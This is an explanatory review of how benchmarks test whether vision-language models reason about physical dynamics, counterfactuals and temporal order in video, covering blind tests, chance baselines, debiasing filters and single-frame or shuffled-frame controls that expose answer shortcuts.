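# Testing whether vision-language models reason about physical dynamics, counterfactuals and change over time

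## What the tests ask, and how a right answer can mislead

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI systems that take images or video together with text and answer in text. Given a clip of a kitchen, such a model can usually say what the cook put in the pan. Researchers also want to know whether it can say what the cook did first, why the pan caught fire, and whether the fire would have started on a lower heat. They test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of clips and questions with known answers, mostly multiple-choice. MMWorld draws its videos from seven disciplines, and CLEVRER pairs what-if questions with computer-generated collisions. Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Watch, Don't Glance* that these abilities matter in practice because a robot that plans its own actions has to foresee what each action would change.

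A high score does not by itself show that a model followed the scene. The model may have picked the right option because the option was worded like an answer, because it described what usually happens, or because a single frame was enough to identify it. Each of these is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability being tested.

### How a video reaches the model

A VLM rarely receives the whole video. Software picks out some of the frames, and a vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures or clips, turns them into lists of numbers that describe what they show. A smaller network, the connector, converts those numbers into tokens, the units in which a language model also reads words. The language model then reads the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting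 with the World through Video*, put the visual part into one line:

z₁ … z_L = P(E(x₁ … x_T))

Here x₁ … x_T are the frames, E is the encoder, P is the connector and L is the number of tokens that reach the language model. Whatever the model can learn from the clip has to pass through those L tokens. A larger L preserves small objects and brief events, but it uses more memory and leaves less room in the model's context window for the instructions and the answer. Designers therefore sample few frames or compress them heavily, and either choice loses information. Wu and colleagues point out that no encoder can recover an event that falls between two sampled frames.

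Models differ a good deal in how many frames of a video they read. Hanif and colleagues' benchmark, GRIP-V, consists of computer-generated clips of up to ten seconds at 24 frames per second. Of the eleven models they tested, two read two frames per second, one read 32 frames per clip, and one read 16, which is one frame in fifteen for a ten-second clip. For the other seven, the hosting service sampled the frames.

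### How a multiple-choice question works

A multiple-choice item has a clip, a question, a few options and a key that marks the right one. The wrong options are called distractors, and their quality matters as much as the question's. In GRIP-V, a program generates each clip from a simulated scene, computes the answer from the same simulation and shuffles the options, so the right answer is A, B, C or D almost equally often.

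Answer options for filmed video can't be computed from a simulation, so people or language models have to write them. *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a test of cause and effect in everyday footage, uses two kinds of distractors. A language model wrote some from the question text alone, while others describe things that appear in the clip but play no causal part. A model that chooses the first kind has presumably relied on what sounds plausible, and one that chooses the second kind on what is in view.

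The model gets the clip, the question, the lettered options and, in GRIP-V, an instruction to reply with only the letter. A program compares the letter with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of matches. Hanif and colleagues count any reply that does not begin with a letter as wrong. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, add a language model to identify the chosen option in longer replies, because the official scoring programs of two benchmarks they used reject correct answers written as sentences. In the open-ended format, the model instead writes its own answer without seeing options, and a judge, usually another language model, grades it.

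### Six kinds of question

Suppose a glass slides across a table and a hand stops it at the edge. A short clip of this could be used to ask at least six kinds of question.

| Kind | Question about the glass | What an honest answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What did the hand touch? | Recognising what is in view |
| Temporal order | Did the hand appear before or after the glass began to slide? | Keeping track of which event came first |
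| Explanation | Why did the glass stop? | Linking an outcome to its cause |
| Prediction | (The clip ends before the hand arrives.) What happens next? | Carrying the visible motion forward |
| Intervention | What happens if I now push the glass ten centimetres further? | Working out the result of an action that nobody in the clip takes |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if the hand had not been there? | Returning to the moment of contact, removing the hand and letting the same scene run on |

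Much of this vocabulary goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) separates association (what does a symptom tell me about a disease?), intervention (if I take aspirin, will my headache go?) and counterfactual (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?). On this account, each level needs information that the levels below it cannot supply, so no amount of observation alone is enough to determine what an action would do.

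*PhysMind* (2026), which describes a system that rebuilds a filmed scene as a runnable simulation, notes that a prediction can often continue motion already on screen, while a counterfactual depends on interactions that the clip does not contain. For example, no frame shows the glass going over the edge. An intervention question also concerns something the clip does not show, but it is about what would follow from the present state. A counterfactual question keeps the facts of what happened, such as the glass's speed and the table it was on, and changes one thing.

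Explaining an event can require counterfactual reasoning. *CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) includes questions about whether one object causes, enables or prevents an outcome for another. To say that a hand prevented a glass from falling is to say that the glass would otherwise have fallen, which is why Pearl classes "why?" questions as counterfactual.

Benchmarks do not use these labels uniformly. *CausalVQA* (2025) separates counterfactual from hypothetical questions and adds anticipation, planning and description. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) has a category for intervention but none called counterfactual. GRIP-V orders its questions in five levels, from direct observation through relations, measurement and multi-step integration to counterfactuals. Its example for the top level is which gears would also reverse if the driving gear did, which is closer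 to an intervention by the definitions in the table. If every gear in the train meshes, the answer is all of them, whatever the clip shows. The clip matters only when a gear slips or has a brake, as in some of the benchmark's scenarios. A label is therefore weak evidence of what a question requires, and the ways a model could reach the answer are a better guide.

### Four routes to one right answer

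The counterfactual question about the glass could have four options: the glass would have slid off and smashed on the floor, stopped on the table, turned back, or risen into the air. The first is correct.

A model can choose the right answer from the wording of the options alone. Two of them are absurd, and the right one is the most specific and eventful. Question writers tend to put more care into the true option, and a model trained on a lot of text can detect that without seeing the question or the clip. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audits 115 video benchmarks and tests for this by giving a model only the answer options.

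General knowledge also leads to the right option. Glasses near edges fall, and people put out a hand to stop things that are about to fall. The wording of the question is another clue, since asking what a hand prevented usually implies that it prevented something. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) argues that, for physics questions in general, familiar rules describe most situations, so a model can often answer correctly from the question text without using the video.

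A model that does look at the video can answer correctly from a single frame. For example, the frame in which a hand meets a glass shows a tilted wrist and a table edge a few centimetres from the glass. From this, a model can reasonably guess that the glass will fall, though the frame gives no information about speed apart from any motion blur.

The question is meant to test only the remaining route, following the motion. Whether the glass would have fallen depends on how fast it was going and how quickly it was slowing. A glass sliding at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Suppose μ is 0.2 and the hand meets the glass 5 cm short of the point where it would tip over. If the glass is moving at 0.6 metres per second when the hand meets it, it would need about 9 cm to stop, so it would go over. At 0.3 metres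 per second it would need little more than 2 cm and would stay on the table. People judge this from the movement without calculating it. A model can do so only if its frames capture the movement, and the faster glass covers its last 20 cm before the hand in about a quarter of a second, so at two frames per second at most one sampled frame falls inside that stretch.

Filming the scene again with the glass moving more slowly, at 0.3 metres per second, changes the right answer to "it would have stopped on the table", even though the question and options stay the same. The option wording, general knowledge and a single frame all still suggest that the glass would fall, so a model that relies on them would get this version wrong.

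Accuracy on a single clip cannot distinguish these routes to a right answer, and there is some evidence that this matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked models to mark when and where the evidence for their answers appeared in CaST-Bench clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct option out of six on 50.34% of questions, but it both answered correctly and located the evidence well on only 7.60%. On 42.26%, it answered correctly but badly placed every piece of evidence it marked. Drawing boxes around moving objects is itself hard, so some of those answers may still rest on a sound reading of the events. Without the video, the model scored 23.14%, against 16.67% for random guessing, so the text alone can account for only part of its success.

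### Where the concern began

Image question answering had the same problem a decade ago. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported how well guessing without seeing the picture worked on VQA, a widely used set of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the annotators saw the picture while writing their questions and seldom asked about objects that weren't in it.

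The bias lies in the link between a question's wording and its answer, so balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have removed it. Goyal and colleagues instead looked for a partner to each picture. Crowd workers saw 24 similar photographs and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that reads only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get at least one wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has nearly twice as many image-question pairs as the original. The best model they tried, trained on the old data, scored 60.36% on the old test and 54.22% on the new one. A model without access to the pictures fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. Workers still found no suitable partner for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new picture had the same answer as the old.

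Even with pairing, the training and test questions shared the same answer patterns, so a model could still score points by learning them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore re-sorted the questions into new training and test sets, VQA-CP, in which the common answers differ. For example, the usual answer to "What color" might be white in training and black in the test. The same type of model that had scored 59.71% on VQA v2 scored 36.33% after the re-sorting. Part of that drop comes from the design, which makes every answer pattern learned in training misleading, so the drop reflects reliance on those patterns more than weakness at recognising pictures. Re-sorting also works only when a model learns from the benchmark's own training questions, so it can't be used on a test-only benchmark. Pairing can, and Krojer et al. (2025) applied it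 to video in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*.

### Chance and the baseline

A score should be judged against what a model could get by guessing. Chance accuracy, the score expected from random guessing, is 25% with four options and 50% with two. On GRIP-V it is 25.6%, because a few questions have only two or three options. Always giving the same letter can score slightly higher. Hanif and colleagues use the most frequent correct letter within each of their forty sub-benchmarks and each rung of the ladder, and this constant-answer baseline scores 28.1%. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) also uses both a random-guessing baseline and one that always gives the most frequent answer.

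Baseline-adjusted accuracy puts the baseline at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The best of the eleven open-weight models on GRIP-V answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, and the weakest answered 31.2%. Constant guessing would get 28.1%. On a scale where constant guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the best model gets (0.556 − 0.281) / (1 − 0.281) = 0.382, or 38.2, and the weakest gets 4.3. The choice of baseline matters somewhat, since a baseline of 25.6% would raise the best model's score to about 40.

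When the number of options varies, the same formula can apply to each question separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of understanding in the audiovisual arts, uses chance as the baseline for each question. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong one loses a third of a point with four options or a full point with two, so random guesses average zero.

The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. In *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), the still-image predecessor of GRIP-V, all sixteen models scored higher on counterfactual questions, which are ranked hardest, than on the multi-step questions one rung below. But for the ten commercially hosted models, the constant-answer baseline also rose, from 27.5% to 41.4%. Claude Sonnet 5's raw accuracy rose from 37.7% to 47.4%, but its adjusted score, calculated with these overall baselines, fell from about 14 to about 10. After adjustment,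 only three of the ten hosted models still improved, and four fell below the baseline.

The formula corrects only for the shortcut its baseline represents. Always answering B takes no knowledge of glasses or table edges, so a model that uses such knowledge to pick options by their wording can still score well above 28.1% without watching the video. *STRAND* (2026), a set of yes-or-no questions about events in video, therefore replaces the 50% random-guessing baseline with others, including a model given only the question and another also given a written caption. Song and colleagues generalise this approach. They run a series of attackers with growing access, from the options alone up to shuffled frames, and find the largest margin over chance that any of them reaches. They then subtract chance and that margin from the score of the model under test. A positive remainder rules out only the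 shortcuts they tried.

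## Answering from the question and the options alone

The blind test gives a model the question and the options but no video. The tester changes nothing else in the input or the scoring. The model's accuracy under these conditions is its blind accuracy, which the tester compares with random guessing and with the same model's accuracy when it has the video. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, a study of questions about traffic accidents, give the two differences names:

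blind gap = blind accuracy − chance accuracy

visual gain = accuracy with video − blind accuracy

A model's full score is the sum of chance accuracy, the blind gap and the visual gain. If a model scores 80% on five-option questions with the video and 45% without it, chance accuracy is 20 points, the blind gap is the 25 points it gains from the text, and the visual gain is the 35 points it gains only with the video.

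Researchers have tested models without the images since the first neural networks that answered questions about pictures. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported that its network answered 19.43% of questions about indoor photographs correctly, and that a version without access to the photographs answered 17.15%. People who guessed without seeing the photographs got 7.86% right. The network without photographs probably did better than they did because it had learned answer patterns from the training data that they could not know.

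Some testers send a black video instead of no video, so that the input keeps its usual form. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) scores each question +1 if the model is right only with the real video, −1 if it is right only with the black one, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the visual gain. A zero can mean that the text was enough or that the model failed both times, so a small visual gain is hard to interpret without the blind accuracy.

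### Six benchmarks without their videos

Piercy and colleagues ran the blind test on six benchmarks with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that accepts video directly. NExT-QA asks what people do in everyday clips and why, EgoSchema uses three-minute clips filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, and LVBench uses very long videos. QBench-Video asks about picture quality, Perception Test uses short staged scenes, and Video-MME v2 is a general test. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

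| Benchmark | Chance | No video | Black screen | Full video | Blind gap | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 80.6 | 27.6 | 33.0 |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 86.7 | 20.3 | 46.4 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 84.1 | 15.4 | 43.7 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 68.2 | 13.9 | 41.5 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 12.1 | 25.3 |
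| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 82.6 | 6.2 | 44.8 |

Blind accuracy is above chance on all six benchmarks, and showing the model a black screen gives nearly the same result as showing it no video. Without the video, the model keeps about half of its full accuracy, but some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Of the points it earns above chance, it keeps 45% on EgoSchema and 12% on Perception Test. Random variation between runs does not explain the gaps, since five repeats of the blind test had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

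The study also includes the reverse condition, in which the model gets the video and an instruction to reply with one letter, but neither the question nor the options. Accuracy then falls to about chance, for example 19.6% on EgoSchema, so the blind advantage does not come from the answer letters. Shuffling the options changed no score by more than 1.3 points, which supports the same conclusion. The reverse condition cannot show the separate contributions of the question and the options, because it removes both.

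Simple rules can produce some of the advantage without a model. Piercy and colleagues wrote five, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule on each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. Those figures overstate what a rule could score in practice, because they chose the best rule after seeing the results. Even so, the blind model beat the best rule by 10.8 points on average.

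Their examples suggest where the rest comes from. One EgoSchema question asks how a person worked with clay and a clay mould, and only one of the five options mentions a clay mould. Another asks for two materials, and only one option names two. An LVBench question asks which floor of a building houses Shibuya Sky, a viewing deck in Tokyo, which someone could look up in a guidebook. By contrast, the blind models missed a question about which instruments were on a stage before the actors arrived, where the options were a harp, a bass, a drum kit and a piano.

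### Which questions a blind model can answer

A benchmark's average score can hide large differences between types of question. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) has 2,023 questions about videos of people caring for dementia patients. Without seeing any frames, one model correctly answered every question about what a caregiver should do in principle, which requires only medical knowledge. It also correctly answered 94% of the questions about a person's attributes, where the question names the attribute. It scored 50%, the same as chance, on two-choice questions about whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately.

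Lee found a similar split in MVBench, a collection of short-video tasks. When the video was replaced with a black screen, accuracy was 86% on questions about scene transitions and 28% on questions about changes of state. An uneven spread of correct answers across the answer letters probably doesn't explain the gap, because the spread was more uneven for the state-change questions. Lee's explanation is that a question about a scene transition already names the transition, while a question about a change of state requires the model to observe the change.

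Lee's results on questions about time are worrying but inconsistent. On Video-MME, an earlier general test, seeing the video raised three models' scores by 38 to 46 points on questions about attributes. For questions labelled temporal reasoning, Lee's text gives a gain of 0 to 9 points, but the paper's table gives 16 to 25, almost the same figures as in the row for action reasoning. By either set of figures, the video helped less with temporal reasoning than with attributes.

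MM-AU, a benchmark of traffic accident videos, is a poor test of whether models can work out causes from video. It asks the same question about every dashcam clip, "What is the cause of the accident?", and takes its distractors from other types of accident. Korkut and colleagues tested four vision-language models on it and found an average accuracy of 53.25% without the video and 48.64% with it. The blind gap (accuracy above chance without the video) was 33 points, and the visual gain was −4.6. Giving one of the models more frames, up to 256, lowered its accuracy further. On SUTD-TrafficQA, another accident benchmark, the same four models averaged 42.71% with the video. Their blind gap there was only 5.9 points and their visual gain was 11.8, so this lower score is better evidence of how well they use video.

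One answer phrase is correct 234 times in MM-AU. A model that has not trained on the benchmark has no information about this repetition, but if it favors the phrase once, it will probably do so every time, so a single lucky preference gives it many correct answers.

### Training on the test set

The last example points to a weakness of the blind test. The test shows what a model can already answer from text, but a benchmark may also contain patterns that a model would have to learn first. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for such patterns before they release a benchmark. The title is deliberately provocative, but training on the test set serves only as an audit, and nobody deploys the trained model.

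This test uses cross-validation to score a language model, Qwen2-7B, that gets no images or video at any stage. The designer divides the test questions at random into five parts, trains the model on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and scores it on the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it. The score is the probability the model assigns to the right option on multiple-choice items, and how close its answer is on items that ask for a number. Comparing the model's scores before and after training separates what it learned from the test set from what it already knew.

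| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

VSI-Bench contains questions about rooms in walk-through videos, such as how many chairs there are, how long a table is, or which object appeared first. Its questions are generated from templates, as are many of those in CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and position in still images, which leaves patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In the depth questions of CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Sizes are also predictable.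 For example, the dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A simple statistical model that used little more than the typical size of each kind of object scored 61.4 on the size questions, compared with 29.9 for always giving the most frequent answer.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, training by contrast barely changed the blind score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Its blind success therefore comes mostly from knowledge acquired in ordinary training. Rebalancing the answers would help VSI-Bench but do little for MMMU, which would need new questions that can't be answered from knowledge alone.

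The exact gains are somewhat uncertain. The CV-Bench gain varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns, and scoring MMMU by the top answer instead of by probability changes its gain from −0.7 to +5.4. Questions about the same room can also fall on both sides of the split, but keeping each room's questions together lowered the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points over all its questions.

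A model can learn to answer without the video even if, as is usual, it has not trained on the test answers. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's own templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the first number would take it for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

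### Removing or rewriting the exposed questions

The same team used its findings to make a smaller version of VSI-Bench, called VSI-Bench-Debiased, by removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. Each type of question has its own filter, which uses only answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind or how often a given option is the right one.

After filtering, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the difference widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, which shows that the widening came from the choice of questions. The difference widened substantially for only two of the seven models, the two with the highest initial scores without video. For the other five, it changed by −0.5 to +2.2 points. The filters also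 changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues advise against treating the smaller version as a replacement for the original, and they did not rerun their audit on it.

A more common way to clean a benchmark is to discard every question that a blind model answers correctly. This also removes good questions. If two blind models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 36% of the questions, even if the text gives no clues (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing image benchmarks without the image. It separates three causes: luck, which is not evidence about the question or the model; poor wording; and a real expectation that the model brings to the question.

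Korkut and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a Shortcut Score, which takes confidence into account and checks whether the video helps. For a question q with K options:

T(q) = average over text-only models of [1 if right, 0 if wrong] × (1 − H / ln K)

V(q) = average over vision-language models of (P_video − P_blind) / (1 − 1/K)

S(q) = T(q) − V(q)

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the K options. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and ln K when it gives every option the same probability. P_video and P_blind are the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to the right option with and without the video. The filter keeps a question if S is at most 0.1.

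Suppose a question has five options and all the models behave alike. If they give the right option a probability of 0.9 both with and without the video, T is 0.71, V is 0, and the question is removed. If they favour the right option with a probability of 0.3 without the video and 0.8 with it, T is 0.02, V is 0.63, and the question is kept. A filter based only on whether the models answered correctly without the video would discard the question in both cases.

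On MM-AU, this filter kept 836 of 2,453 questions. The blind gap of LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used in the filtering, fell from 25.7 to 10.4, and its visual gain rose from −0.2 to 7.4. On VRU-Accident, a dataset about pedestrians and cyclists, its visual gain rose from 12.9 to 25.5.

The reported comparison with a simpler filter, B-Clean, is inconsistent with the paper's own definition of visual gain. B-Clean discards a question if either of two blind models answers it correctly. Korkut and colleagues report that it lowered the visual gain to −19.91 on MM-AU and −10.65 on VRU-Accident, and they conclude that it discards questions that need the video. On the MM-AU questions that B-Clean kept, LLaVA-OneVision scored 23.54% with video, and a blind gap of −5.02 puts its blind accuracy at 14.98%. The visual gain is therefore +8.6, and the same calculation gives +30.6 for VRU-Accident. The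 reported −10.65 equals the drop in accuracy with video after filtering, which suggests that someone subtracted the wrong number. By the stated formula, B-Clean produced a larger visual gain than the Shortcut Score on both benchmarks.

B-Clean is not necessarily the better filter, because it pushed blind accuracy below chance. The wording of the remaining questions therefore tends to point toward wrong answers, and a model gains from the video partly because the text is misleading. The Shortcut Score has a milder form of the same problem, since it keeps questions on which the video already helped the models used for filtering. If a question needs the video but all of those models get it wrong, it adds nothing to V, so the score does not reflect that need.

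The results of any filter of this kind depend on the models used. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, point out that testing with a narrow group of models can make a question seem to need the image, or not to need it, because of those models' particular weaknesses. As a check, they had people mark whether the picture alone, the text alone, either one, or only the two together was enough to answer each of 1,000 items from each of three image benchmarks. Lee found the same dependence in video. Results from three models agreed on which types of question needed the video but not on which individual questions did, and only 10.3% of questions were answered correctly with the video and incorrectly without it by all three.

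Questions that a blind model can answer can be rewritten instead of filtered out, but the rewriting can introduce errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *NARU* to build 1,481 questions about long Japanese videos. When a blind model answered a question correctly, a second program looked for the clue it had used, such as the right answer being the only polite one. A third program then rewrote the question or its options. This process repeated until the blind model's success rate was close to chance or the attempts ran out. Afterwards, 28 native speakers checked the results against the videos. Of 1,483 rewritten items, they accepted 949 unchanged and revised 532, correcting the answer in 436 cases. Some of those errors may predate the rewriting, although an earlier group of 40 annotators had already checked every item.

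### Hiding the options until the search is over

Options can help a model by giving it answers to choose from, and they can also guide the search of an agent, a model that works in several steps. An agent with a long video calls tools to read captions, find clips or inspect frames, then uses each result to decide what to look at next. If one option mentions a red car, the agent can search for one.

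Piercy and colleagues built Option-Delayed Replay to separate the two effects. The agent first works through the question without seeing any options, and the software records each step. The software then restores the state from a chosen step, adds the options and lets the agent continue. Options added halfway can still influence the rest of the search, but if they are added at the last step, the agent can only choose among them using what it has already found.

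They tested three agents on the six benchmarks. In all 18 combinations, accuracy with the options revealed at the last step was within 3.4 points of accuracy with the options visible from the start. On EgoSchema, their own agent scored 81.0% with the options visible from the start, 80.2% from halfway and 80.8% at the end. Revealing the options halfway changed which tools the agent used, with clip searches rising from 4.0% to 10.1% of its next actions, but it did not move the search to other parts of the video or end it earlier.

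The options therefore help little with the search, so the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores must arise mostly when the agent answers. How much of the gap comes from the model rather than the scoring depends on the benchmark. In the open-ended format, one of two language-model judges accepted only 18.2% of the same EgoSchema agent's answers. When another model matched these answers to the closest option, 72.8% were right. The agent had never seen the options, so most of the 63-point gap on EgoSchema comes from how the judge scored the answers. EgoSchema's correct options are often long summaries, and the judge compares each free answer with that exact summary. The matching model may have raised the 72.8% slightly, since it also reads the question and the options.

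The results differ on LVBench, where the agent scored 58.7% open-ended, 67.8% after matching, 79.2% with the options at the last step and 82.3% with the options throughout. Matching recovers 9 of the 24 points between the lowest and highest scores, and letting the agent choose at the last step recovers another 11. Some of those 11 points come from fair help in understanding the question. A person asked what would have happened to the glass without the hand might say "it would have fallen" and learn only from the options that the question was also about whether it smashed. The rest may come from elimination, which the replay does not prevent because the agent sees all the options before it answers.

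The size of the gap also depends on the score an answer needs to count as correct. The judges rate each answer from 0 to 100, and Piercy and colleagues count 80 or more as correct, which gives an average gap of 29.1 points. The gap would be 13.0 points with a threshold of 50 and 42.2 with a threshold of 90. The 29-point fall in accuracy without the options therefore partly reflects the choice of threshold, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to guessing.

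### From a blind score to a conclusion about the model

A high blind score shows that a model could answer without the video, but not that it ignores the video when it has one. Researchers who work on text faced the same question earlier. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models that see only the second sentence do surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the sentences left clues to the answer in them.

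Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model given both sentences still relies on clues in just one of them. On one well-known dataset, a model that saw part of the input scored 70%, and one that saw all of it scored 91%. The researchers then took examples that had been answered correctly by a model with partial input or one that only counts words, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. In one example, the second sentence says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence put her in a green field, which contradicts this, and the new one has the ox carrying her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the second sentence would keep its old answer and be wrong. The full model gave the new answer 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of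 change they tried, and 42% of the time for the eighth. They conclude that a partial-input score is a warning sign but cannot prove that a model ignores the rest of the input.

The same logic applies to video, but the numbers may not carry over, because those models had trained on thousands of examples of the task, while a vision-language model usually meets a benchmark without such training. There is some direct evidence that models do not always keep their blind answer once they are given the video. One NExT-QA question asks how a girl picks up cooked food. The blind models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, correctly chose tongs, but Gemini switched to "with her hands" when it was given the video. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that models differ considerably in how much they rely on blind shortcuts. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was less accurate than some others but relied on these shortcuts far less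 than models of its size. On single questions, the measures of how a model reached its answer had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right.

On EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without it, so the video turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 33 of every 100 questions. For the questions it got right both times, the two scores don't show whether it used the video, guessed from the text, or did some of each. Finding out requires changing the video so that the correct answer changes, as in the second filming of the glass.

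A low blind score also doesn't prove that language patterns can't solve a benchmark's questions, because a model may learn those patterns through training. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for videos from a wearable camera, gave its questions and options to Qwen3-8B. The model scored 23.8%, against 25% for guessing, and the paper concludes that language patterns alone cannot solve the questions. The result shows only that this model could not solve them without training. In the audit by Brown and colleagues, the blind model started with similar scores on two benchmarks, 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers had already removed questions that blind models could answer. After training on other questions from the same benchmark, the model gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

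The wording of the prompt can also lower a blind score. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered questions about images it never received. It was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when simply asked the question. A tester who tells the model to guess may therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

Finally, a blind test cannot detect a shortcut in the image itself, because removing the image also removes the shortcut, and the resulting drop in accuracy is counted as visual gain. *MedQA-MM* (2026) searched the images in medical questions for such shortcuts and found thousands of visible labels, hand-drawn marks and traces of particular devices. Across 13 model configurations, accuracy averaged 62.63% with the image, question and options, and 53.96% with the text alone. Without the question, the models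 still chose the right option 43.84% of the time from the image and options, against 29.71% from the options alone.

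## Answering from one frame, a caption or shuffled frames

The blind test removes the whole video, so a large visual gain can still come from a single frame. Questions about order, speed or cause are supposed to need more than one frame. To check whether they do, testers commonly use four controls that give the model only part of the video, and measure how much of the score it recovers.

| Control | What the model gets | What it lacks |
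|---|---|---|
| One frame | One picture, often the first or the middle frame | Motion, order and every other moment |
| Captions | A written description of each sampled frame, in order | The pixels, and whatever the captions leave out |
| A tenth of the clip | Frames from one short stretch only | Events outside that stretch |
| Shuffled frames | All the usual frames in scrambled order | The order in which things happened |

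Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, uses two differences to summarise the results:

multi-frame gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with one frame

order gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with shuffled frames

One frame of the hand touching the glass does not show whether the hand appeared before or after the glass began to slide. Shuffled frames might, because individual frames can still contain clues to the order of events. If one shows the glass halfway across the table with no hand in view, the hand came later, wherever that frame falls in the shuffled sequence.

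### From single frames to tests of motion

*Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much of a video benchmark a model could solve through image understanding alone. It used an "atemporal probe", a model that answers from one selected frame. The probe often did well compared with large video models, even on questions written about complex events.

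In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model on one randomly chosen frame per video. At test time they combined its predictions from several frames, and it matched the best systems on a range of datasets. This shows that a model could do well on these datasets by recognising objects and scenes. The model saw several frames at test time, so the result does not show that one frame was always enough.

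Benchmark designers responded with tests of motion itself. TempCompass (2024) has 410 videos and 1,580 multiple-choice questions about action, speed, direction, attribute change and event order. It also includes reversed copies of some clips, and the reversal can change the right answer. Rahman measured both gains on TempCompass for two families of open models. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over model sizes.

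| Aspect | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order gain, Molmo2 | Order gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of attribute | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The action questions hardly test reasoning about change over time. Models answer about half of them correctly when the frames are blank, while guessing would get 29% right. The speed questions require several frames, but the order of the frames hardly matters.

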